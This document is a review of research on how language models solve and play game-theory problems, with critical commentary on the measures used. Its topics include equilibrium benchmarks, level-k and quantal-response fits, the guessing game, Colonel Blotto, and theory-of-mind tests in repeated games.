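Matching pennies is a simple example of the jump. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, whether the stake is a penny or a thousandth of a penny. When the stake is zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and many solvers will return a pure one such as "always heads". A negligible change in payoffs can therefore move the answer treated as correct from 50% heads to 100%.

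A game can also have many equilibria at ordinary stakes. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran standard solvers on six small zero-sum games that have a range of equilibria. In one, the row player has two ordinary rows and a safe row. Any strategy that plays the second row twice as often as the first is an equilibrium strategy, however often it plays the safe row. One solver used the safe row about 35% of the time, another 17% and a third less than 1%. All three answers are right or very nearly so, but a marker who had run only the first solver would penalise a model for giving the third solver's answer. This should seldom matter in a fully random matrix, which usually has just one equilibrium, but it could easily matter in a game designed by hand.

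In games that are not zero-sum, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, so the meaning of a score depends on which equilibrium is the baseline. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of the same model play each other on payoff tables with up to ten options per player. A score of 0 means the total payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 means the best possible total. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 across table sizes. Sinishaw and colleagues describe such results as beating the equilibrium, which is misleading. In their opening example, two players who both choose option A get 3 and 2 instead of the baseline's 1.2 each, but both choosing A is also an equilibrium of that game, so the copies had found a better equilibrium than the baseline.

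### The untrained model and two simple rules

The main model in the random-matrix study is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues gave it 50 matrices of each size, had it answer each one four times, and counted only the best answer. They compared it with two rules that use no language model. The first always answers with the even mix. The second, maximin, picks the row where the row player's lowest payoff is highest and the column where the row player's highest payoff is lowest. In the example above, maximin picks R2 and C2.

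The table gives success rates in percent. The trained versions come in below.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Even mix | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on solutions, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on solutions, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on scores, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
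| Trained on scores, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |

Nie and colleagues report that the same untrained model answers textbook games perfectly, and they conclude that its apparent skill at named games is recall. The model is certainly weak on random matrices, where it did much worse than the simple maximin rule.

Maximin does so well partly because many small games don't require mixing. Four different numbers can be arranged in a 2×2 matrix in 24 ways, and 16 of these give a game with an equilibrium in which each player picks one option, which maximin always finds. Only 30% of 3×3 games with no ties have such an equilibrium, so most of maximin's 74% there comes from the lenient threshold. Success on this test is therefore only weak evidence that a model can calculate a mixed strategy.

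Some of the drop in performance between textbook games and random matrices could also be due to harder arithmetic. The equilibrium of a textbook game is usually a single pair of choices or an even mix, while that of a random matrix may require awkward fractions. Testing the same textbook matrices with and without their names would better isolate the effect of the name.

Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate from 34% to 10% on 2×2 games and from 18% to 2% on 3×3 games. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led it to match templates instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but the model may instead have copied the format of the examples and done less work of its own. The success rates are consistent with both explanations.

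### Training on small games

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on 2×2 and 3×3 games in two ways, adjusting less than 1% of its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the solver's equilibrium for each matrix. In the other method, called VERGE, the model was given no solutions. It produced eight answers per game, and the training favoured those with lower exploitability. Every step used new matrices, so the model had no repeated games to memorise.

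Both versions improved on larger games that were absent from their training. On 5×5 games, the average success rate rose from 2% to 61% with supervised fine-tuning and to 37% with VERGE, although VERGE's three training runs varied widely (58%, 40% and 14%). Nie and colleagues note that both averages are higher than maximin's 28%.

But that comparison counts the best of four attempts by the trained models, while maximin, a rule that never mixes strategies, gets one attempt. On first answers, supervised fine-tuning reached 33% on 5×5 games and 12% on 7×7 games, which is barely distinguishable from maximin's 28% and 10% with 50 games per size. VERGE's first answers were worse than maximin's at every size in the table except 2×2. The training clearly taught the model something, but it hadn't yet made the model more reliable than maximin on larger games.

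To check whether the trained model had learned a general method, Nie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns, added a constant to every payoff or multiplied all the payoffs by a positive number. These changes shouldn't affect how good an answer is, and on average they changed the score by less than 0.06. This rules out some crude shortcuts, such as favouring the first row, but a model that always gave equal probability to every action would also pass the shuffling test perfectly.

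The steadiness of exploitability suggested that VERGE might handle payoffs drawn from a different distribution better than supervised fine-tuning. In a first run on 8×8 games with payoffs from a bell curve, VERGE led by 83% to 50%. When Nie and colleagues repeated the test with 100 games and three training runs of each method, supervised fine-tuning led by 49% to 36%. The theorem is about a fixed answer and a changing matrix, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the score will give good answers to new kinds of matrix.

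### Long prompts and hard games

Both trained versions succeeded on fewer than 10% of 12×12 games. A 12×12 game requires a longer prompt and an answer with 24 probabilities, so the failures might have had little to do with strategy. Nie and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by adding irrelevant text to 3×3 prompts until they were as long as the 12×12 ones. The success rate was still 83%, so prompt length was not the main problem.

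The second test hid a 3×3 game inside a larger matrix. The added rows paid the row player less than any original payoff, and the added columns paid the row player more than any original payoff in the original rows. Neither player has a reason to use the additions, so the equilibrium stays the same. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 95% of these games at 12×12 and 97% at 20×20, while the untrained model solved almost none. The trained model could evidently write out a valid answer of that length, so its main difficulty with ordinary 12×12 games was finding a good strategy.

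Nie and colleagues go further and credit the trained models with recognising which options are dominated, meaning worse than another option whatever the opponent does. Their evidence is a control that used random added rows and columns, where success fell to 6% or less at 12×12. But with random additions, the solution of the small game is no longer the solution of the whole matrix. A model that solved only the small block would therefore pass when the added options are dominated and fail when they are random, which is the pattern they found. Scattering the small game's rows and columns through the matrix would be a better check.

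Training on larger games improved the model's strategy but could make its answers invalid. When the training games ranged from 3×3 to 5×5, success on 7×7 games rose to 62%, but the model no longer produced any valid answers on 12×12 games. Training it to write out its working brought the share of valid answers back to 93%, but the success rate was only 4%.

Larger games are not always harder. With payoffs drawn from a bell curve, a model that gave every action equal probability would have passed a third of the 8×8 games and all of the 20×20 games. Across 20 columns, high and low payoffs largely cancel out, so no row is much better than the others against an opponent who plays every column with equal probability.

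### What carries over to stronger models

Nie and colleagues did not test a frontier model, and they say their findings don't establish a general law. The largest model they tried, Qwen3-32B, scored close to zero, but only 8% of its answers were in a valid format. In TMGBench, the same model correctly named the equilibria of about 99% of bare 2×2 matrices. That task is easier because it involves no probabilities, but the result makes it very unlikely that the model couldn't read a small payoff matrix.

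Requiring the models to answer only in JSON may also have held them back, because it leaves little room for working. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave random 2×2 zero-sum games to Qwen3 32B and two other open models, and trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, on each model's internal activity. The probe's estimates of the equilibrium were more accurate than the models' own answers. The same kind of probe did little better than chance when given only the raw payoffs, so the models must have done some of the computation. A wrong answer given without working therefore doesn't prove that the model had only recall to rely on.

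Newer models that reason before answering can solve at least small games. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six of them a variant of matching pennies without its name and with neutral letters for the options. The row player's payoffs, in dollars, looked like this in one version:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 400 | 100 |
| Bottom | 100 | 200 |

The column player gets $200 for a mismatch (Top and Right, or Bottom and Left) and $100 for a match. In equilibrium, the row player picks each row half the time, so the column player expects the same payoff from Left and Right. The column player picks Left only a quarter of the time, because picking it more often would lead the row player to always try for the $400.

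Foster read a sample of the replies in full. Qwen3.8 27B worked out the equilibrium correctly in all 12 of its replies and Gemma 4 31B in all 16. Claude Haiku 5.5 stated its own mix correctly in 17 of 20. These models still chose a single option, often the same one every time. Foster also varied the stakes. When the largest prize was eight times the smallest, all six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose Top as the row player in at least 95% of their replies, averaged over the different stakes.

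Choosing Top once is not a mistake against an opponent playing the equilibrium, just as playing Rock once is not a mistake against such an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. But opponents can exploit a model that always chooses Top if they can learn how it usually plays, which is a realistic worry if many people use the same model.

Part of the problem is that language models are bad at choosing at random even when they know what probabilities to use. In *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025), models asked to answer "1" with 49% probability answered "0" almost every time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked out the right mix for a version of matching pennies and then failed to play it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) argues that studies often confuse this difficulty in randomising with a failure to see that randomising is a good idea. The criticism applies to Silva's first experiment,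 in which the model knew the equilibrium but randomised poorly.

Foster separated the two by offering the models a random number generator. When the prompt stated the probabilities to use, the generator cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, Haiku used the generator almost every time and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of the games with unequal prizes and remained about as predictable as before. Nie and colleagues ask for probabilities instead of moves, which avoids the problem of producing random moves but can't show whether a model would choose to randomise.

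A model can sometimes recognise a game even when the prompt doesn't name it. Foster took the game from a 2001 study by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, and Gemini named one or both of them in 13% of its replies, although the prompt mentioned neither. The share was highest, at 42%, in a version with a prize that Goeree and Holt had not used. Changing the prize had not hidden the game's structure, which is a good reason to draw the entire matrix at random.

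Other results for frontier models are less direct. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), they broke even against exact equilibrium play in small card games, which suggests considerable skill with hidden-card games. Cobben and colleagues recorded about 91% equilibrium choices on bare Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but this is weaker evidence because betrayal is the better choice there whatever the other player does. None of these studies tests whether a frontier model can find the equilibrium of a random 5×5 or 12×12 matrix. Such a test would need to specify whether the model may run code, since a short program can solve a 12×12 zero-sum game in a fraction of a second.

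## Measuring depth of reasoning when people do not play the equilibrium

A player who works out the equilibrium can still lose to people who don't play it. Economists have studied such games since the 1990s, and they model how many steps ahead each player thinks. Several benchmarks now fit these models to LLMs' choices to measure how deeply an LLM reasons about other players, rather than how close it comes to equilibrium.

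### Why zero loses the guessing game

In the guessing game, which economists also call the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this step gives 15, 10, 7 and so on toward 0, the Nash equilibrium.

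Hardly anyone plays the equilibrium, which is 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, nobody chose 0, only 6% chose a number below 10, and the average was 36.7. The target was two-thirds of that average, or 24.5, so a guess of 0 would have lost to any guess from 1 to 48. A score for closeness to equilibrium would still rank 0 above 24, which was almost exactly right.

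The game is different with two players, because the lower number always wins. If one picks 0 and the other 50, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 0. A player who picks 0 can't lose, but only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences picked 0.

One solution is to score models against people's actual guesses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with records of human play from MobLab, a platform for economic games.

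### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player ignores the others and usually picks at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If the target is p times the average, a level-k player guesses 50 × pᵏ, which gives the sequence above when p is 2/3.

It is odd to assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution:

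f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps. A player at step k knows the relative shares of players at the steps below, but assumes that nobody else has reached step k. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) gives the example of τ = 1.5, where a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. The player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the best guess is 26.7. A level-2 player in the simpler model would guess 22.2.

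To estimate τ, researchers look for the value that makes the observed choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

### Quantal response equilibrium and the meaning of λ

Level-k players can be wrong about the others but respond perfectly to what they believe. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players are right about the others but choose imprecisely. The usual version is the logit formula, which gives the probability of choosing action a:

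P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and u(a) is the average payoff of action a, given how the other players behave. The other players' probabilities come from the same formula, which makes this an equilibrium. The parameter λ (lambda) is the player's precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing a best response.

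If the payoffs of two actions differ by d, a player chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)). When d = 1, that probability is 50% at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2.

The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. Suppose that a player picks the better action 88% of the time when the difference is 1, so the fitted λ is 2. The tester then doubles every payoff, and the player behaves exactly as before. The difference is now 2, and a λ of 1 is enough to give 88%. The fitted λ has halved although the player hasn't changed, so estimates from games with different payoff scales aren't comparable. (Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn the λ estimates from their four-game benchmark.)

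### Jia and colleagues: 22 models in 13 games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combine both ideas in a model called truncated QRE. Each player draws a level from a Poisson distribution with mean τ and expects the other players to be a mixture of lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy. A level-k player then chooses with the logit formula, using λ = γk, so level 0 plays at random and higher levels reason more deeply and choose more precisely. For each LLM and each game, Jia and colleagues estimate τ, which they treat as the depth of reasoning, and γ, which is meant to absorb the noise.

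The 22 LLMs include six small ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Nine of the 13 games are three versions each of a competitive game, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other four are one in which players take turns, two in which players don't know which of two payoff matrices applies, and a signalling game in which one player sees a false matrix. The LLMs played each game 30 times. The prompt told them to maximise their own number and to answer with only a row or column.

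OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest τ, or shared it, in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. These are some of the estimates:

| | Competitive | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 3.98 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 3.59 |
| Granite 3.1 (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 2.83 |

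Model size was a poor predictor of reasoning depth, since the tiny Granite model ranked first in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma. Six LLMs also had a higher τ than human players in a game from a 1994 experiment. Jia and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because many applications need a model that reasons like people rather than one that outdoes them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is poorly suited to measuring depth of reasoning, because players at level 1 and every level above it make the same choice, to betray. If these players make no errors, only level-0 players, whose share is e^(−τ), stay silent, and they do so half the time. The betrayal rate is therefore 1 − ½e^(−τ), which is 82% for τ = 1 and 99% for τ = 4. A higher τ in this game shows that the LLM betrayed more consistently, but not whether it took further steps of reasoning.

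Some other estimates of τ are meaningless. When γ is 0, every level picks at random, so any value of τ fits equally well. Claude 3 Opus has a τ of 3.39 in the basic Stag Hunt, but its γ is 0 and the fit is no better than chance. In one of the games with two possible matrices, five LLMs share the top τ of 4.225, but for at least three of them, including o1, the fit is no better than chance. Jia and colleagues publish these diagnostics in an appendix and explain that values near chance indicate random play, but they still count the top τ in such games as a first place.

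For o1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimated τ of 0.14 is inconsistent with the reported likelihood. At that τ, at least 87% of o1's choices should be random, and a player that random could not have an almost perfect likelihood. The ranking of the leading LLMs is therefore much less certain than estimates given to three decimal places suggest.

### Step-by-step prompts and personas

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. In the basic competitive game, τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 for Claude 3 Opus and fell from 1.54 to 0.51 for GPT-4o. Claude misread some payoffs but corrected the mistake, while GPT-4o started from a wrong assumption about its opponent and never corrected it. The size of Claude's improvement is unknown, because its first estimate is another fit at chance level. Longer reasoning wasn't better among the three leading LLMs. In the competitive game, o1 had a far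 higher τ than R1 but used fewer tokens (word fragments), averaging about 7,700 to R1's 11,000.

Jia and colleagues also told the LLMs to imagine a person of a given age, sex, education, religion, politics and so on, and to consider how that person makes decisions. They used regression to estimate each trait's effect on τ. A female persona raised τ by 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. R1's τ rose by 0.30 with a homosexual persona and fell by 0.18 with a persona who had little schooling.

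Jia and colleagues interpret these shifts as evidence of social bias. But their main analysis has 484 coefficients, one for each of 22 traits in each of 22 LLMs. About 24 should pass a 5% significance test by chance, and about 30 did. The effect of the female persona is more credible than most, since it appeared in three LLMs and passed a 1% test in two. The prompt also asks the LLM to imitate another person's decisions, so a change in τ could reflect a stereotype of that person rather than a change in the LLM's own ability to reason.

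### CHBench: memory, chat and the fitted level

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *CHBench* that winnings, too, are a poor measure of reasoning. In their example, a version of Chicken, two players lose 8 each if both stand firm and get 1 each if both give way. If only one stands firm, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The best response to someone who picks at random is always to give way, which earns 0.5 on average, while the random player averages 3 without any reasoning.

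CHBench estimates levels of reasoning from choices. Six LLMs from 2024 played 15 two-player games (four classic types and 11 random matrices) for 30 rounds against each opponent, producing 14,400 choices. Liu and colleagues fitted two models to these choices by maximum likelihood, using levels 0 to 3. They ran each fit ten times from random starting points and kept the best. The level-k model estimates the share of each level and how often players at that level make mistakes. The Poisson model has a single parameter per player.

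In the standard condition, the LLMs didn't see the results of earlier rounds. The memory condition added a record of all previous choices and payoffs. In the chat condition, the LLM discussed the game with an "advisor", another copy of itself, before playing. These are the average levels from the level-k version:

| | Standard | Chat | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.96 |
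| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.08 |

Memory raised every LLM's level, and chat lowered every level except DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues conclude that memory improves strategic reasoning and chat damages it. But an LLM with a record of past rounds no longer has to work out what its opponent will do. If the opponent plays like a level-1 player, responding to its last few moves looks like level 2. The lower levels with chat could reflect a change in aims, since Liu and colleagues suggest the conversations made the LLMs more cooperative. Staying silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a best response at any level, so fitting a level to a deliberately cooperative player means treating its cooperation as random or mistaken.

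Liu and colleagues also found that each LLM's level hardly varied between opponents, and they take this as evidence that the measure is robust. In the standard condition, the LLMs had no information about their opponents, so they had nothing to adapt to. The levels remained fairly stable when the LLMs had memory, but this isn't obviously a good sign, because a player who reasons well about others should sometimes choose differently against a different opponent.

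### Models and people in the same games

Alekseenko and colleagues had five LLMs play the guessing game in 16 settings from earlier human experiments, with 50 answers per setting. In Nagel's two-thirds version, where people averaged 36.7, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.9, Claude Sonnet 4 16.2, GPT-4o 22.0 and GPT-4o mini 22.2. The two GPT models were the furthest from equilibrium and the closest to the number that would have won against the human players.

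The guesses depended on the description of the other players. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 when they were described as people who had done well on a test of careful thinking, and 24.9 when they were described as having done badly. Gemini may have been sensibly modelling its opponents, but the prompt also told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as the others, so it may instead have been playing the part of a less able person.

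A guess of 0 cannot lose in the two-player game, but none of the LLMs reliably found this strategy. Against first-year economics students, their average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. GPT-4o mini explained one of its guesses by going from 50 to 33 to 22, which is the standard argument for a large group.

Results for people and LLMs also depend heavily on the game. Kader and Lee estimated τ in several games, using 100 runs per LLM and data from earlier human experiments. In the two-person guessing games, the players have different ranges and multipliers, and each wants to guess close to their own multiplier times the other's guess. In the 11–20 game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The safe request is 20, the best response to it is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

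| | Guessing game, 2/3 | Guessing game, 4/3 | Two-person guessing | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that LLMs trained to reason often match or exceed people. These models did so in the standard guessing game, and o1 also did so in the two-person games, but people were well ahead in the 11–20 game. The human estimate of 0 in the first column is hard to believe, because people's average guess was well below 50. Its confidence interval reaches 1.09, and a single average depth probably fits such scattered guesses badly. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, another study of the guessing game, places its LLM agents between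 levels 0 and 1, below people.

The largest recent contest used Colonel Blotto, a game with no single best strategy. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the player with more trips to a state wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) collected 207 human entries and 207 from 26 LLMs, and played every entry against every other. People took all top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the LLMs.

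According to the title, humans outperform LLMs, but this is true only on average across all the LLMs entered, some of which had as few as one billion parameters. The published scores imply an average of about 238 points for the human entries and 175 for the LLMs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291 and GPT-5 277, so the best LLMs of 2025 beat the average human entrant but not the best human entrants.

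The contest is also good evidence that deeper reasoning doesn't always earn more points. Dagaev and colleagues count an almost even split as level 0, and each further level gives up one more state to strengthen the rest. Among the human entries, level 4, with five strong states, earned 34 to 44 more points than level 0. Levels 1 to 3 had no clear advantage, and going beyond level 4 gave a weak benefit in only one of three tournaments.

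### From a fitted level to a way of thinking

Jia and colleagues describe τ as the number of layers of reasoning about the other player's reasoning, but their own evidence casts doubt on this. In the competitive game, o1 had the highest fitted τ, at almost five. Yet in nearly every reasoning record they collected, o1 wrote that it would use minimax, the same worst-case rule as maximin. That rule compares payoffs and requires no prediction about what the opponent believes.

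A recalled answer can have the same effect. GPT-4o's weak γ-Bench score on the four-thirds guessing game suggested recall. In Kader and Lee's tests, every LLM's estimated depth of reasoning fell sharply on this version, although its guesses (50, 67, 89, 100) reach the equilibrium in fewer steps than usual. Kader and Lee suspect that the LLMs had mostly seen versions in which the guesses go down. The upward version may also be harder to work out, since people's estimate was low on it too, but theirs showed no comparable drop.

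Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that compressing Qwen 2.5 models, which means storing their internal numbers less precisely to save memory, can change their apparent level of reasoning. The version with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.9 with the strongest compression, 44.5 with a milder one and 39.2 with none. The same model looks almost perfectly rational under the strongest compression and seems to do hardly any reasoning under the milder one.

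The version with 32 billion parameters guessed 44.44 at every setting. That is between levels 0 and 1 on the usual scale, which starts from a guess of 50. But it is also the level-2 guess if the reasoning starts from 100, the highest possible guess (100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.44). In the 11–20 game, a request can match more than one level even when the starting point is fixed. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) points out that a level-9 player requests 11, a level-10 player goes back to 20, and a level-11 player requests 19, the same as a level-1 player.

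Changing an LLM's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, can have the same effect as changing λ. An LLM gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. This is the logit formula with 1/T in place of λ. If the scores for two answers differ by 1, the LLM gives the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, so changing this setting alone doubles its apparent precision. Teo adds that a higher temperature only spreads the guesses around one value, whereas people's guesses cluster around several. He came closer to the human spread by pooling different models and settings.

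A player's measured level also depends on what they think of their opponents. Someone who fully understands the guessing game but expects ordinary opponents will guess about 24 and look like a level-2 player, while someone who overestimates the others will guess 0 and look perfectly rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the same people chose lower numbers against LLMs than against other people, and often chose 0. The two LLMs they faced, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both guessed 50.

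Researchers who use these models have some good replies. Kader and Lee asked the LLMs about the rules and had them choose a best response to known guesses. All of the LLMs answered correctly for the standard guessing game, so a low level in that game is unlikely to come from misunderstanding it. Kader and Lee also varied the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75, which had little effect on the estimates. Recall is a weaker explanation for the two-person guessing games, which appear less often in the literature and in which o1 still scored above people. Economists also infer people's levels from their choices, without seeing their thoughts. Dagaev and colleagues accept that different processes can lead to the same choice.

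These replies justify using a fitted level to summarise behaviour, and the summary can be useful if it predicts choices in new games. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) sets up such a test for simulated people, with 2,502 human choices in 884 versions of the 11–20 game that were not in the data used to build the simulation. Claims about an LLM's thinking need a different check. A tester could ask the LLM to predict the average and see whether its own guess is two-thirds of that number. An LLM that predicts 36 and guesses 24 has responded to a belief about the other players, while one that predicts 36 and guesses 0 has probably recalled the textbook answer.

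## Predicting an opponent and responding to one: repeated matrix games

When two players play each other repeatedly, earlier rounds are evidence of what each will do next. A tester can then check separately whether a model predicts its opponent's next move and whether it chooses a good response. Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks check only the prediction, and that a good prediction score is weak evidence of how a model will play.

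### Two measures and a link between them

Suppose that an opponent makes the moves a₁ to a_T over T rounds, and a model predicts â₁ to â_T. The literal theory of mind loss is

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here φ is any way of summarising the moves, such as by the intention behind them, and D is the distance between the two summaries. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

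The functional theory of mind regret is

Δ = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is what the model earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible play against this opponent would have earned. Dividing Δ by T gives the average loss per round. The model's predictions don't appear in this formula, so a player who wins without forming any view of the opponent gets a perfect score. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by the problem it solves. (*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the same term for behaviour consistent with keeping, updating and using a model of what others know and want.)

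To connect the two measures, Riemer and colleagues also calculate how much a player would lose by always choosing the best response to the model's predictions.

### A hundred rounds against one repeated move

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the opponent picked one move at random and repeated it for 100 rounds. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues ran a simple learning program that keeps a table of what each move has earned. The program had to learn the payoffs by trial and error.

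| | Correct predictions | Loss per round if it followed them | Actual loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The middle column is calculated from the first. A player who responds to a wrong prediction ties or loses instead of winning, and so gets 1 or 2 points less, or 1.5 on average. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted wrongly 7.9% of the time, which should have lost it about 0.12 points a round. Its actual loss was seven times as large. Picking moves at random would have lost 1 point a round, so the model did only slightly better than chance against a very easy opponent.

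The prediction scores are less impressive than they look because Riemer and colleagues gave the model a written record of the game that ended just before the other player's latest move, then compared the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. If the previous 50 lines all report the same choice, a program trained to continue text will predict that choice again, whether or not it recognizes that the text describes a player.

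When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral for its prediction as an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they also asked it to think step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing. In that condition it lost 0.65 a round, while following its predictions would have lost it 1.00. So the gap between good prediction and bad play depends on how the prediction is elicited, and it reversed with step-by-step prompting.

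### Other games, partners and prompts

Riemer and colleagues added two games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose between two options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. One option pays the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other reverses these payoffs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the players earn 8 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing.

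Llama 3 70B, a stronger model, was tested with many prompts, some of which included the partner's next move. The table gives the loss per round against partners that never changed their move.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Plain question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Step by step | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
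| Step by step, with three worked examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Predict first, then choose | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Told the partner's next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Told the next move, but not the history | 1.28 | 2.06 | 0.21 |

No prompt worked well in every game, and the worked examples that nearly solved rock-paper-scissors made play much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last two rows matter most because Llama 3 was told the opponent's next move and had nothing left to predict, yet it still lost more than the table-based program. Without the history, it lost 1.28 a round at rock-paper-scissors, which is worse than random play.

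A lack of theory of mind can't explain the failures there, because the model had the rules and the opponent's move and only had to look up which reply wins. The options were called J, F and B in these tests, so it couldn't use its knowledge that paper beats rock. It probably did better with the history because it could repeat whatever had won before. Removing the history shortens the prompt considerably, yet performance got worse in two of the three games, which counts against Riemer and colleagues' explanation that the model has difficulty reasoning over long prompts.

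Riemer and colleagues included the Prisoner's Dilemma to cover a range of incentives, partly to check whether general altruism could explain the losses. That is a sensible control, but a loss against a fixed partner in this game means that the model failed to defect, not that it mispredicted the partner.

The tests also included opponents that react to the model's moves. The rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the model's previous move. After Rock it plays Paper, so the model can win every round by cycling through Scissors, Paper and Rock. This requires a step of reasoning about the other player, and none of the three LLMs managed it. Mixtral, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 lost between 0.90 and 1.54 a round with every prompt, compared with 0.21 for the table-based program.

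In the Battle of the Sexes, the reacting partner copies the model's previous choice. When given worked examples, Mistral Large 2 lost only 0.03 a round, far less than the table-based program. But a player that always chooses its favourite option will do very well against a partner that copies it, so the model could have achieved this result without adapting.

### GPT-4 and the partner who takes turns

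*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner case of a model that predicts its opponent's moves but doesn't respond to them. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models played 1,224 two-by-two games of ten rounds each. Each model's score was its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had tried to maximize its earnings. GPT-4 scored highest overall, at 0.85. It scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

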